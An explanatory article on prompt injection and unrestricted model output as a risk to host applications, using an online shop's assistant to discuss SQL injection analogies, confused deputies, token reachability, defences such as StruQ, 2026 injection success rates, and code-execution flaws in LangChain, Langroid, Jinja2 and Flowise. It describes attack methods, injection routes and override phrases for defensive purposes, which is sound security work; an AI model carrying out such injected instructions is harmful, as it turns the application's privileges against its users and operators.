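# Prompt injection and unrestricted model output as a security risk to the host application

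## The host application, the attacker and the component that uses the output

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The attacker supplies input that makes the model depart from the task its developer set. On its own, this only produces unexpected text. It becomes a security problem when other software acts on that text, as when a database runs it as a query or a browser treats it as part of a web page. The attacker can then influence the database or browser through the model's output, and may have had no other way to reach them.

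The host application is the program that sends prompts to the model and uses its output. A downstream component, called a sink in security papers, is whatever uses that output next, whether a browser, a database, a code interpreter or a human reader.

### A shop's help assistant

An online shop might have a help assistant on its website. The developer's instructions tell the model to answer questions about orders and deliveries, be brief and stay on the subject. A customer types a question into the chat box. The host application, which runs on the shop's server, joins the instructions and the question into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns a reply, and code in the host application determines where the reply goes.

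| What the model returns | What the host application does with it | Downstream component |
|---|---|---|
| An answer in words | Inserts it into the chat page | The customer's browser |
| A query about an order | Sends it to the order database | The database |
| A tool call to look up a delivery | Runs the named function | The courier's tracking service |

A tool call is structured output that names a function for the host application to run and gives its arguments, here the delivery number. The model produces a few lines of text, and the host application carries them out using the shop's credentials, because the model has no connection of its own to the courier. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes the same arrangement for web applications in general, with the model between the page the user sees and the services behind it.

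An application can join its instructions to the user's question simply by putting one after the other. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2022), shows how to build a translation service this way, with the user's sentence added to the end of a one-line instruction to translate it. Later interfaces gave the developer's instructions a separate slot, the system prompt, but in *Prompt injection*, Willison (2023) used it to tell GPT-4 to translate into French and still found user text that made it answer in pirate English. More recently, Willison has pointed to 2026 research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that labelling text in this way still does not reliably separate privileged text from a user's.

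### When a database reads data as a command

The older problem behind the name needs no language model. Suppose the shop also has a plain search form that finds orders by surname. Its code pastes whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks in a line of SQL, the language in which programs query many databases:

`SELECT status FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

When someone named O'Brien uses the form, the line ends in `surname = 'O'Brien'`. The database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark, tries to parse `Brien'` as the next part of the command, and stops with an error. An attacker who understands this mistake can put real SQL after the apostrophe. Willison's example is a username that closes the quotation early and then adds a command to delete the table of users.

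Programmers have well-tried remedies. Escaping rewrites special characters so that a downstream component treats text as data and not as commands; the apostrophe becomes just another character in a name. A parameterised query goes further. The developer sends the command with a placeholder in it, the visitor's text travels separately as the value, and nothing in the value can change the command. Such fixes work because a database really does handle instructions and data differently, as David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains. (David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and signs without a full surname.)

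### A model between the user and the database

If the shop replaces the form with the assistant and lets the model write the SQL, a customer can ask in ordinary English for the orders of everyone in the same street. Escaping the question has no effect, because it contains no special characters. The model may well turn it into correct SQL, which the database runs. Researchers have demonstrated such prompt-to-SQL attacks. Parameterised queries do not prevent them either, because they protect values inside a command whose structure the developer fixed, and here, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out, the model generates the structure.

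The shop has two places where someone's data can pass for instructions, the prompt and the database. Engineers know how to secure the database, but nobody has an equivalent method for the prompt. In 2022, Willison first hoped for an interface with separate inputs for instructions and data, which the model would interpret differently. In April 2023 he added a note calling this "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with current architectures. According to David C, this is because a model only predicts the next token, or chunk of text, from the text so far, and has no separate channel to which a developer could confine data. Training models to favour the developer's instructions, or marking which parts of a prompt are data, can lower the odds of an attack, but neither enforces a separation between instructions and data.

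David C concludes that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a cure. In an August 2025 talk, Willison still introduced it as "SQL injection, with prompts". They disagree less than they seem to, because Willison is comparing the cause and David C is objecting to what people infer about the remedy. The comparison is exact about the cause, which is joining trusted instructions to untrusted input.

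A web form passes on exactly what the visitor typed, but a model may refuse, rephrase or garble it, and the same text can succeed on one try and fail on the next. Newer models refuse more often. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found that simple phrases telling a model to ignore its previous instructions no longer worked reliably. This inconsistency gives the shop only limited protection, because an attacker can try again, and it makes reported flaws harder to confirm. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024), about Google's scheme for paying outsiders who report flaws, describes staff who cannot tell whether a report is mistaken or the fault just appears about once in a hundred attempts.

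### The name, and jailbreaking

Several people had the idea of prompt injection in 2022. On 3 May the company Preamble privately told OpenAI, the maker of GPT-3, about an injection weakness it had found while using the model to classify text. OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour, and Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) made the report public that September. On 13 May a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, wondered whether services built on GPT-3 were open to an equivalent of SQL injection, "like, a prompt-injection attack?" The name caught on only after 12 September, when Willison proposed it in response to examples by Riley Goodside, in which GPT-3 printed a phrase the user had chosen instead of completing a translation. Willison (2025) has since credited @himbodhisattva with coining the term.

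People often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, or getting around a model's safety training, a usage Willison (2024) objected to. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions of both terms. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that works by joining untrusted input to the developer's trusted prompt, and he does not count attacks without this step. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model. Usage remains unsettled. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for developers, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*.

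Willison's distinction is more useful for the shop. If a customer coaxes instructions for a weapon out of the assistant, the safety training has failed, which is mainly a problem for the company that made the model. But the safety training may do nothing to stop a customer from getting the assistant to write a query for a neighbour's orders, since the query is an ordinary line of SQL. It is harmful only because of who asked for it and which database will run it, and the model may have no information about either.

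### What the attacker has and wants

The main attacker is an ordinary customer with access to the chat box, who has no staff password, cannot reach the server or the database directly, and cannot alter the model or the developer's instructions. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian make nearly the same assumptions for their test application, TicketOracle, but add a public form through which anyone can store text, such as a review. Their attacker knows that the application has a model with a tool for fetching web addresses and can guess the conventional names of internal pages, but knows nothing else about the installation. This seems a fair minimum to plan for. The customer also has time to make repeated attempts. David C expects attackers to need several to refine their text, and therefore recommends logging failed tool calls.

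Such a customer might want a stranger's address, a refund, the use of the shop's server, or some embarrassing words under the shop's name. All of these involve attacker-chosen content, which is output whose relevant part the attacker decided and the developer did not. This becomes a breach only when the customer uses the model to get a downstream component to do something the shop would have refused to do for that customer directly. Looking up a stranger's order is a breach, but looking up one's own order or making the assistant talk like a pirate is not.

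Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) treats the ability to insert text into a prompt as a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes the model's behaviour. The severity then depends on how the product uses the manipulated response.

In direct injection, the customer types the attack text into the chat box. In indirect injection, a term that Willison credits to Kai Greshake and colleagues, the attacker puts the text in a page, file or record that the model later reads. In the shop, the text might be in a product review and take effect when somebody else asks the assistant about the product. The two differ mainly in whose access the attacker uses. With direct injection, the attacker is the user and gains at most what the host application can do in that session. With indirect injection, the user is a victim, and the attacker gains whatever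 the assistant can do for that user, such as reading past orders. An outsider who has never opened the chat box can attempt indirect injection, as can an ordinary customer if the shop accepts reviews.

OWASP's description of prompt injection does not require an attacker. In one of its scenarios, a company hides an instruction in a job description to catch applications written by AI, and an applicant unaware of the instruction triggers it by using a model to polish a CV.

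### The confused deputy

The order database would return a stranger's address because the request comes from the host application, which has permission. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its privileges induces it to use them on their behalf.

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system allowed it to write files there. Users could also choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing information. Hardy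 insists that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when they gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the user and the system, but no way to indicate which one a particular request relied on.

The shop's assistant is in the same position. It has to serve every customer, so its database account can read every order, and the database checks only that account. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite a real case that Sumit Shah published in 2025. A public chatbot took order numbers from customers' messages, looked them up without checking who was asking, and gave out other people's email and delivery addresses.

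David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", arguing that engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but can only reduce the risk with a model. Designers should therefore ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call. If the outcome would be intolerable, they should perhaps not use a model for the job.

That is discouraging about models, but less so about applications. Hardy proposed capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The compiler would then write to a user's file with only the user's authority, and it would not have to get better at judging requests. The shop can do something similar. If the host application attaches the logged-in customer's identity to each lookup, and the database returns only that customer's orders, then a successful injection through the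 chat box yields only orders the customer could already see. David C recommends a rule of this kind, taken from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing.

Shah's chatbot also fits the main finding of Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, that the model usually carries an attack to an existing flaw rather than creating one. A lookup that never checks who owns the order would be just as insecure behind a web form. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian examine eight classic kinds of web vulnerability and trace each to a fault in conventional code, such as a page that displays text without escaping it.

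The finding deserves some caution. Three of the eight cases were built by analogy, and only one of those three was tested. The cases were also chosen to cover classic web flaws and exclude attacks in which model output runs as program code, so it is not very surprising that the flaws found were classic ones. Some attacks fit the description badly. In a shop that lets the model write SQL, customers could not submit queries before the model was added, so the flaw is new, though it lies in the design and not in the model. David C describes a recruiter's system in which a candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The harm there comes entirely from somebody acting on a wrong answer, not from a database or browser malfunction, so escaping the output would not prevent it. "Usually" therefore seems about right. The finding is mostly good news for the shop, since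 its developers know how to add an ownership check.

### Do users who steer their own session harm only themselves?

If a customer tricks the assistant into giving a silly reply that appears on their own screen and goes nowhere else, that is their own affair. Willison, who has helped publicise prompt injection, says of applications that show output only to the person who sent the input that "it's not a crisis". Microsoft put such cases out of scope in 2023, and Google (2023) did the same for jailbreaks and false statements in a user's own session. Cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs a script that an attacker supplied, provides a precedent from before language models. Microsoft's severity scale for online services rates it as low if the victim has to enter the malicious code personally.

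The customer may obtain one thing that belongs to the shop, the developer's instructions, if the model repeats them. Willison advises treating these instructions as public from the start. Microsoft's severity table for AI puts extracting them out of scope, whatever they contain, while Google accepts reports when the extracted text includes sensitive information. A shop that keeps passwords out of its prompt loses little if the instructions are revealed.

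However, vendors' reward rules support the sceptic less than they seem to. Brown and Jaycox give three reasons for excluding jailbreaks, and the effect on the user's own session is only one of them. The other two, that duplicates are hard to identify and that the supply of jailbreaks may be infinite, have to do with running a reward scheme more than with harm. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported in 2025 that Google's new scheme also excluded prompt injections, which it treated as content-related issues, though Google still wanted to hear about them.

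The larger problem with the objection is that it assumes output goes only to the user's screen. In the shop, only the text answer goes there. The query runs in the database and the tool call runs on the shop's server, regardless of whose chat window they came from. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* compares passing on unchecked output to giving users indirect access to additional functionality, and warns that the impact grows when the application grants the model privileges beyond those meant for its users. This is the confused deputy problem again, because the attacker uses the shop's authority without leaving their own session.

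Even a text reply may reach people other than the customer who received it. If the shop saves conversations and a support worker later opens one, a script that could previously run only in the customer's browser will run in the employee's if the page displays the saved reply without escaping it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe this route for reports, support tickets, comments and chat histories. Microsoft assigns higher severity when a product shows the manipulated response to other users or uses it to make decisions that affect them.

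Vendors' severity ratings can still obscure the danger to the host application. Microsoft rates prompt injection as critical or important when it lets an attacker take another user's data or perform privileged actions on another user's behalf, and treats merely influencing the output as a content issue. None of these descriptions covers a customer who damages the shop's own server. Such attacks fall under older categories such as tampering, which Microsoft says still apply to AI systems.

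When an application publishes its model's output, there is no private session, and other people can see what an attacker makes the model write. In September 2022 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work. Users quickly began steering its replies, and Willison recorded one containing a threat to overthrow the president unless he supported remote work. The user only had to write a post of their own for the threat to appear in public under the startup's name.

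## Why a prompted model can return almost any string

A model writes a reply one token at a time, and the developer's instructions change how likely each token is without removing any. The output space, the set of all texts the model could return to the host application, is therefore as large with strict instructions as with none. For example, a customer may get a shop's assistant to talk like a pirate even though the developer told it to stay on the subject of orders and deliveries.

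### How the model chooses a token

At each step the model reads all the text so far, including the developer's instructions, the customer's message and the part of the reply it has already written. It then computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

`p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / (exp(z(1)/T) + exp(z(2)/T) + … + exp(z(V)/T))`

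Here z(i) is the score of token i, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The software running the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end.

The exponential of any number is greater than zero, so every token has some chance of coming next. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and that is above zero too. (A computer may round a very small probability down to zero, but this is an accident of arithmetic and no basis for security.)

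Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens and the temperature were 1. With invented scores, the first word of the assistant's reply might look like this:

| Token | Score, ordinary question | Probability | Score, request for pirate talk | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your | 5 | 95.3% | 5 | 26.5% |
| Sorry | 2 | 4.7% | 2 | 1.3% |
| Arr | −5 | 0.004% | 6 | 72.1% |

The developer's instructions help keep the score of "Arr" low. Stricter instructions might lower it further, but no finite score gives a probability of zero.

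In practice, many applications cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, so with k = 2 the ordinary question could never produce "Arr". Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p; at p = 0.95 only "Your" would be left. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so each prompt has only one output.

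These settings greatly shrink the output space for any one prompt, but the attacker writes part of the prompt. If a customer asks for pirate talk, "Arr" becomes the most likely token, and all three settings keep it. A security assessment therefore has to consider whatever the model would return to any message a customer could send. Constrained decoding is different because it removes tokens that would break a required format, however high their scores.

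The softmax argument establishes only that instructions do not rule a text out. If each token in a 200-token reply has a probability of one in a thousand, the whole reply has a probability of 10^-600, and nobody will ever see it. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether an attacker can make such a text likely.

### Which tokens a short prompt can reach

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, borrowed the idea of a reachable set from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system towards a desired state. Given some fixed text, the reachable set contains every output that some added prompt can produce. They used a search program to look for prompts of up to ten tokens that, when placed before a passage of Wikipedia text, would make a chosen token the model's top choice for the next one. Decoding was greedy, so the output did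 not depend on random sampling.

Across three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, the program could make the model output the token that really came next in Wikipedia more than 97% of the time. This is the least surprising result, since models learn to predict such text. The program succeeded at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens that each model ranked most likely. When the researchers picked targets from the whole range, from most to least likely, it succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7b.

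The 46% is a lower bound, because a failed search does not prove that no suitable prompt exists. A token's original rank had almost no bearing on how long the prompt had to be. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after the program added four tokens or fewer. A developer therefore cannot rule out a reply just because the model would hardly ever give it unprompted.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on what prompts can do to a single self-attention layer, the part of a model where tokens influence one another. If the fixed text pushes the layer's output away from the target by more than kγ, no prompt of k tokens can bring it back. The quantity γ depends on the fixed text, the layer's weights and the maximum size allowed for an added token's numerical representation. Because the threshold grows in proportion to k, the theorem rules out fewer outputs for longer prompts.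 It does not extend to a complete model, and it offers little assurance to a shop whose customers can type hundreds of words.

These experiments are three years old, used small models and targeted single tokens. For all but the shortest prompts, the search also needed the model's internal gradients, which a customer of the shop would not have. An earlier analysis by Soatto and colleagues covered only "meaningful sentences". Bhargava and colleagues also allowed nonsense, which is more relevant to security because an attacker doesn't need to write sensibly.

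### The size of the space, and who fills it

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^200, or 10^1000, possible replies of 200 tokens. Choosing one takes about 3,300 bits of information, compared with 2.3 bits for choosing one of five labels. These figures are upper limits on how much an attacker can decide. The number of useful replies is far smaller, because most token sequences are gibberish and different sequences can spell the same text. But a harmful database query may need only twenty tokens, and there are 10^100 possible sequences of that length. If the host application accepts only five labels, an attacker can't write a query and can at worst obtain the wrong label, which could be expensive if one of the labels approves refunds.

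An attacker who wants a particular string can put it in the message and ask the model to repeat it, without using a search program to find strange prompts. Suppose the string is 200 random tokens that appear nowhere in the training data. Without the string in the prompt, the model might give each token the same one-in-100,000 chance as any other, so the whole string would have a probability of 10^-1000. If the string is in the prompt and the model copies each token with 99.9% reliability, the probability is 0.999^200, or about 82%.

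The assistant also has to copy text in its ordinary work. It repeats order numbers, quotes addresses back to customers and spells unfamiliar surnames, so the shop needs a model that can reproduce text it has never seen.

Models can also translate, join fragments, correct spelling and convert one format into another. A customer might describe a piece of code in French, or supply it in parts, and get the complete code back. The dangerous string then appears in the output but never in the input, so a filter that searches customers' messages for it finds nothing. Removing all mention of database attacks from the model's training data would not help much either, because the attacker can supply that knowledge in the prompt.

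### Repeated attempts

A model may refuse or garble such a request, but the customer can send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer cuts the success rate to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 3,000 attempts, ten times as many, for the same chance.

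Independence means that the result of one attempt doesn't help predict the next. This assumption fails completely under greedy decoding, at least in principle, because sending the same message 300 times gives the same reply 300 times. It also fails when an attacker learns from each refusal, in which case the formula underestimates the attacker's chance of success.

According to VentureBeat, a single injection attempt against an agent using Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, to operate a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 95% by the sixteenth attempt. The measured rate was only 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards. Presumably some test scenarios were easy to break and others resisted almost every attempt, so a second attempt was less likely to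 work on a scenario where the first had failed. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

The formula therefore overestimated the danger in this case, but repeated attempts still raised the attacker's chance of success from about one in six to nearly four in five.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in training

The easiest defence is a sentence in the system prompt telling the model to ignore any instructions in the customer's text. Both this sentence and the attacker's text work by shifting the model's token scores. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier tests in which such warnings failed against the best attacks.

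Their defence tries to give the model the two separate inputs that Willison hoped for in 2022. They compare the problem to early payphones, which signalled to the exchange with a 2600 Hz tone on the same line that carried the caller's voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box made the same tone, and people used it to call for free until the phone system moved its signals to a separate channel.

StruQ has two parts. The first is a front end, ordinary code that receives the developer's prompt and the untrusted data separately. It joins them with reserved separator tokens and deletes anything in the data that could pass for a separator. This blocks a strong form of attack in which the data contains a fake reply to the developer's task, followed by a new task in the same format. The second is a model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned to carry out only the instruction in the prompt, using ordinary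 examples mixed with examples that had an extra instruction hidden in the data.

In tests on Llama and Mistral models, every attack using a hand-written technique succeeded less than 2% of the time. Automated attacks succeeded more often. On Llama, the success rate fell from 97% to 9% for a method in which a language model writes and refines the attack text, and from 97% to 58% for greedy coordinate gradient, the algorithm that Bhargava and colleagues used for their longer prompts. The model remained about as useful as before. The initial 97% success rate is also evidence that an optimised prompt can get a model to carry out a whole instruction, as well as produce a chosen token.

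The gap between 2% and 58% reflects a difference between the front end and the model. The front end is conventional code, so it deletes reserved separators every time. The model has only learned to disregard instructions in the data, and a search algorithm can look for text that makes it follow them anyway.

StruQ is also better suited to programs that score CVs or sort emails, where nothing in the data should count as an instruction, than to the shop's chat box, where the assistant is supposed to follow customers' instructions, such as "tell me where my parcel is".

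The instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues introduced a few months after the first version of StruQ, deals with this by training the model to rank three levels of text. The developer's system message comes first, then the user's message, then text that a tool returns. The assistant can then obey the customer except where the developer has said otherwise. OpenAI put the scheme into GPT-4o mini. Chen and colleagues report that a narrower defence called Jatmo brought attack success below 1%, but a shop would need to fine-tune a separate model for each task.

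Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) report in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* that detectors and fine-tuned models used as defences often do well on fixed benchmarks but are vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them.

### Injection rates in 2026

Developers of the leading models now train against attackers that adapt. OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model that invents injection attacks, and uses those attacks to train its other models to resist them. In one set of indirect injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded in 84%, compared with 13% for human testers.

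The effect on measured rates has been large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure for direct attacks on Sol comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

| Attacks that succeeded | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection, OpenAI's own test | 0.05% | 0.01% |
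| Indirect injection, OpenAI's own test | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Indirect injection, Gray Swan's test, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Gray Swan, an outside company, tests AI systems by attacking them. Its benchmark contains 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. The goals of these attacks include stealing data and making unauthorised payments.

Astra's rate is about eighteen times lower than Sol's on OpenAI's indirect test, but only about three times lower on Gray Swan's. Some of the difference may come from how each test counts attempts. A more worrying possibility is that models learn to resist only the kinds of attacks GPT-Red tends to produce, because OpenAI uses it both to train and to test them. Gray Swan's external test is probably the better guide to how the models would handle an attacker they haven't been trained against.

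Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, also shows progress. The model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test reported, although it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The Decoder gives a 3.7% success rate for attacks on Opus 5 through a web browser. The rate fell to zero in products where an attacker also has to get past two layers outside the model, one that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions before they run.

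Newer models do not always resist prompt injection better than older ones. Mowshowitz noted in *GPT 5.5* that resistance on one of OpenAI's tests had dropped from 99.8% for GPT-5.4 to 96.3% for GPT-5.5, though he thought the earlier score was too high for the test to be realistic. OpenAI has since retired two of its older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also describes Mythos 5 and its safeguards as less effective at blocking injection. A shop that switches to a newer model for its better writing may therefore get weaker protection against injection.

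### How much a low rate is worth

At Astra's rate for direct injection, a customer would need about 30,000 independent attempts for a 95% chance of success. At a hundred messages a day, that would take ten months, and the shop would log every message. Few people would go to that trouble for a voucher. The shop can easily make the attack slower by limiting how many messages an account may send. Even though rates this low are above zero, they should end most casual abuse.

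Indirect injection poses a greater risk because the attacker does not have to repeat the attack. If an attacker writes one poisoned product review that comes up in 10,000 customers' conversations, and each conversation has a 0.21% chance of going wrong, about 21 customers are affected on average.

Every published rate is also an average over the attacks that testers chose to include, while a real attacker can choose the most effective one. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in test environments, not the chance of a breach in a real product. Parameterised queries don't need a success rate, because they block SQL injection however many times a visitor tries.

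Specialists who follow the falling rates still consider the problem unsolved. Poireault (2026) reports on a June talk by Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. Fogel gives much the same reason as David C, which is that instructions and data reach the model through a single channel. Fogel therefore wants defenders to work harder to limit what an agent can do after an injection succeeds.

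The shop could still be at risk even if the model scored 100% on OpenAI's test for direct injection, which measures whether a user can override higher-priority instructions. If the shop lets the model write SQL and its instructions never say whose orders a customer may see, a customer who asks for a neighbour's orders doesn't override any instruction. The model could write the query because both the developer and the customer had asked for what it was doing.

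How low the attack success rate has to be depends on how much damage one successful attack could do. A shop can probably afford an assistant that gives away a £5 voucher once in 10,000 attempts. The same rate is much too high if the assistant's database account has permission to delete every order, and removing that permission would be easier than waiting for a better model.

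## Output run as code or as a system command

When a host application runs a model's reply as a program, the reply can do whatever the application's account on the server can do. That usually includes reading files, opening network connections and starting other programs. Suppose the shop lets customers ask its assistant about their own spending, and one of them wants to know how much they spent on shoes last year. The host application might find the answer like this:

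1. It puts the question into a prompt that describes a table of the customer's orders and asks for Python code to compute the answer.
2. The model returns a few lines of Python.
3. The host application passes those lines to `exec`, a function that runs a piece of text as a Python program.
4. The program adds up the orders, and the host application shows the customer the total.

The prompt mentions only the table, but `exec` doesn't limit the code to it. The code runs inside the host application's process, where it can also get the database password and use it to access everyone else's orders. A customer who can get the model to write different Python has remote code execution, the ability to run programs they choose on someone else's machine.

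### Why developers run model output

Language models produce digits by predicting them, so they can get long calculations wrong. They are much better at copying numbers into a formula. In an example from the documentation of LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models, a user asks for 551368 divided by 82. The model writes `551368 / 82`, and an ordinary evaluator returns 6724.

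A developer can't foresee every way someone might want to group, filter or plot a table, but a model can write code for each request. The red team at the chip company NVIDIA, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses before release, reports that developers may first run generated code to draw plots, then extend the method to calculations, database queries and data analysis. The team considers running generated code one of the most serious problems it keeps finding.

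The feature is hard to secure because an attack is processed in the same way as a legitimate question. Escaping works in the shop's search form because a surname is always data. The model's reply, however, has to run as code, so escaping it would stop it from running and the customer would never get a total.

A model's resistance to prompt injection gives only limited protection, because a question about the server's files may not contradict any instruction. The model can also write destructive code by mistake, without an attacker. LangChain (2023) acknowledged this risk when it reorganised its library.

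### LangChain's maths chain

An early case is CVE-2023-29374, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws. It concerns LangChain, which offered ready-made sequences of steps called chains. Its maths chain took questions in ordinary English, such as what the first six Fibonacci numbers add up to. The chain put the question into a template that asked the model for Python code, then ran the reply.

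NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* traces the flaw to an assumption that the template would make the model write only code for maths problems. The chain therefore treated the reply as trusted, although anyone who typed a question could influence it. NVIDIA's testers simply asked the model to repeat some Python code that they supplied. It did, and the chain ran the code, which listed the contents of a file. The same method would have worked with nearly any other Python code.

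LangChain received the first public report of the flaw on 30 January 2023 and two more in February. NVIDIA requested a CVE number at the end of March because the flaw was severe and LangChain had not dealt with it promptly. OSV's *LangChain vulnerable to code injection* (2023), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 and lists versions up to 0.0.131 as affected. By version 0.0.141, LangChain had blocked the attack that NVIDIA used.

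The repaired chain evaluates the reply with numexpr, a library for numerical expressions, instead of `exec`, and supplies only two named values, pi and e. But numexpr itself passed the text to `eval`, which evaluates text as a Python expression. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) records that attackers could still run arbitrary code through numexpr in LangChain 0.0.245. Limiting the named values doesn't confine a Python expression, because even a plain number has a reference to its type, through which the expression can reach much of the running program.

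According to NumExpr's *Release Notes*, its developers added a filter because many projects seemed to be using the library on text from users. The filter rejects double underscores, colons, semicolons and most uses of a dot to access a value's attributes. The next two releases loosened it, partly because it had rejected numbers in scientific notation, and one of them also added an option to turn it off. LangChain made numexpr optional in version 0.0.308, but its *LLMMathChain* reference page still recommends a calculator that uses the same numexpr function.

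In July 2023, LangChain moved all the components that had led to CVE entries into a separate package, `langchain_experimental`, but similar flaws then appeared there. A chain for symbolic algebra, added that October, sent text to a SymPy function that also uses `eval`, according to GitLab's *CVE-2024-46946* (2024). Safety's *langchain-experimental* page lists another flaw that let attackers bypass the fix for an earlier one. Both numexpr and SymPy appear to do only mathematics, so a developer who wants to avoid running Python has to check what the library does with the text.

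### A formula in a structured reply

Langroid, another library for building on language models, had a flaw of this kind involving structured output (CVE-2025-46725). *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Langroid agent produced a query plan with a field named `dataframe_calc`, which held a calculation to perform on a table. The agent passed the field's contents to an evaluation function in pandas, a Python library for working with tables. An attacker could use this to run commands and take over the host machine.

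Here the agent trusted one field of a query plan. A plan can have all the right fields, each containing text as required, even when the text in one of them is an attacker's program. Checking the format of a reply therefore gives little protection if the host application then runs part of it as code. Ma and colleagues collected 41 flaws that depended on a model's behaviour, and about half of them involved generated code or expressions.

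### A reply used as a template

Template engines such as Jinja2 fill gaps in text that a developer has written. The shop might use one for its order confirmations, with gaps for the customer's name and the delivery date. The gaps can also contain expressions, which the engine evaluates on the server.

If an application passes a model's reply to a template engine as the template itself, the engine evaluates any template syntax in the reply. If the developer writes the template and passes the reply as a value, the engine inserts the reply into the finished text without evaluating it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount a case from Fengyu Liu and colleagues in which an application used the reply as a Jinja2 template. An attacker could get the model to return template syntax, which the engine evaluated, running an operating-system command. How far such an attack goes depends on the engine, the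 objects available to the template and any sandbox around it.

Passing the reply as a value works much like a parameterised query. It doesn't help when users are meant to write their own templates. The developer then needs a template engine that can substitute values but cannot evaluate expressions, or has to run the engine in an isolated environment.

Researchers have built tools to find such paths automatically. AgentFuzz, by Fengyu Liu and colleagues (2025), looks for places where untrusted input travels through an agent to a dangerous operation. LLMSmith, by Tong Liu and colleagues (2024), analyses source code without running it, tracing paths from a user's input through the model to functions that execute code. It then tries prompts to find out whether an attacker could use each path. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian report that LLMSmith found 20 vulnerabilities across 11 frameworks, so the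 problem evidently extends beyond the library containing the maths chain. Eleven of the vulnerabilities received CVE numbers.

### Flowise's CSV agent

Flowise is an open-source tool for building applications by dragging blocks around a screen. Its CSV Agent block answers questions about a file of tabular data. OSV's *Flowise* entry describes how the block turns a question into running code. The block reads the names and types of the file's columns and puts them into a prompt with the user's question. The prompt tells the model to write Python that uses pandas, and not to import modules, open files or use the operating system. The block checks the reply against a list of forbidden patterns and, if none match, runs the code in Pyodide, a version of Python that works inside JavaScript programs.

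Of the three apparent protections in this arrangement, the list of forbidden patterns was the only real barrier. The warning, like any sentence in a prompt, only makes some replies less likely. Pyodide can isolate code in some settings, but in Flowise it was connected to the surrounding JavaScript process, and Rapid7 explains that Python code could use this connection to run commands on the server.

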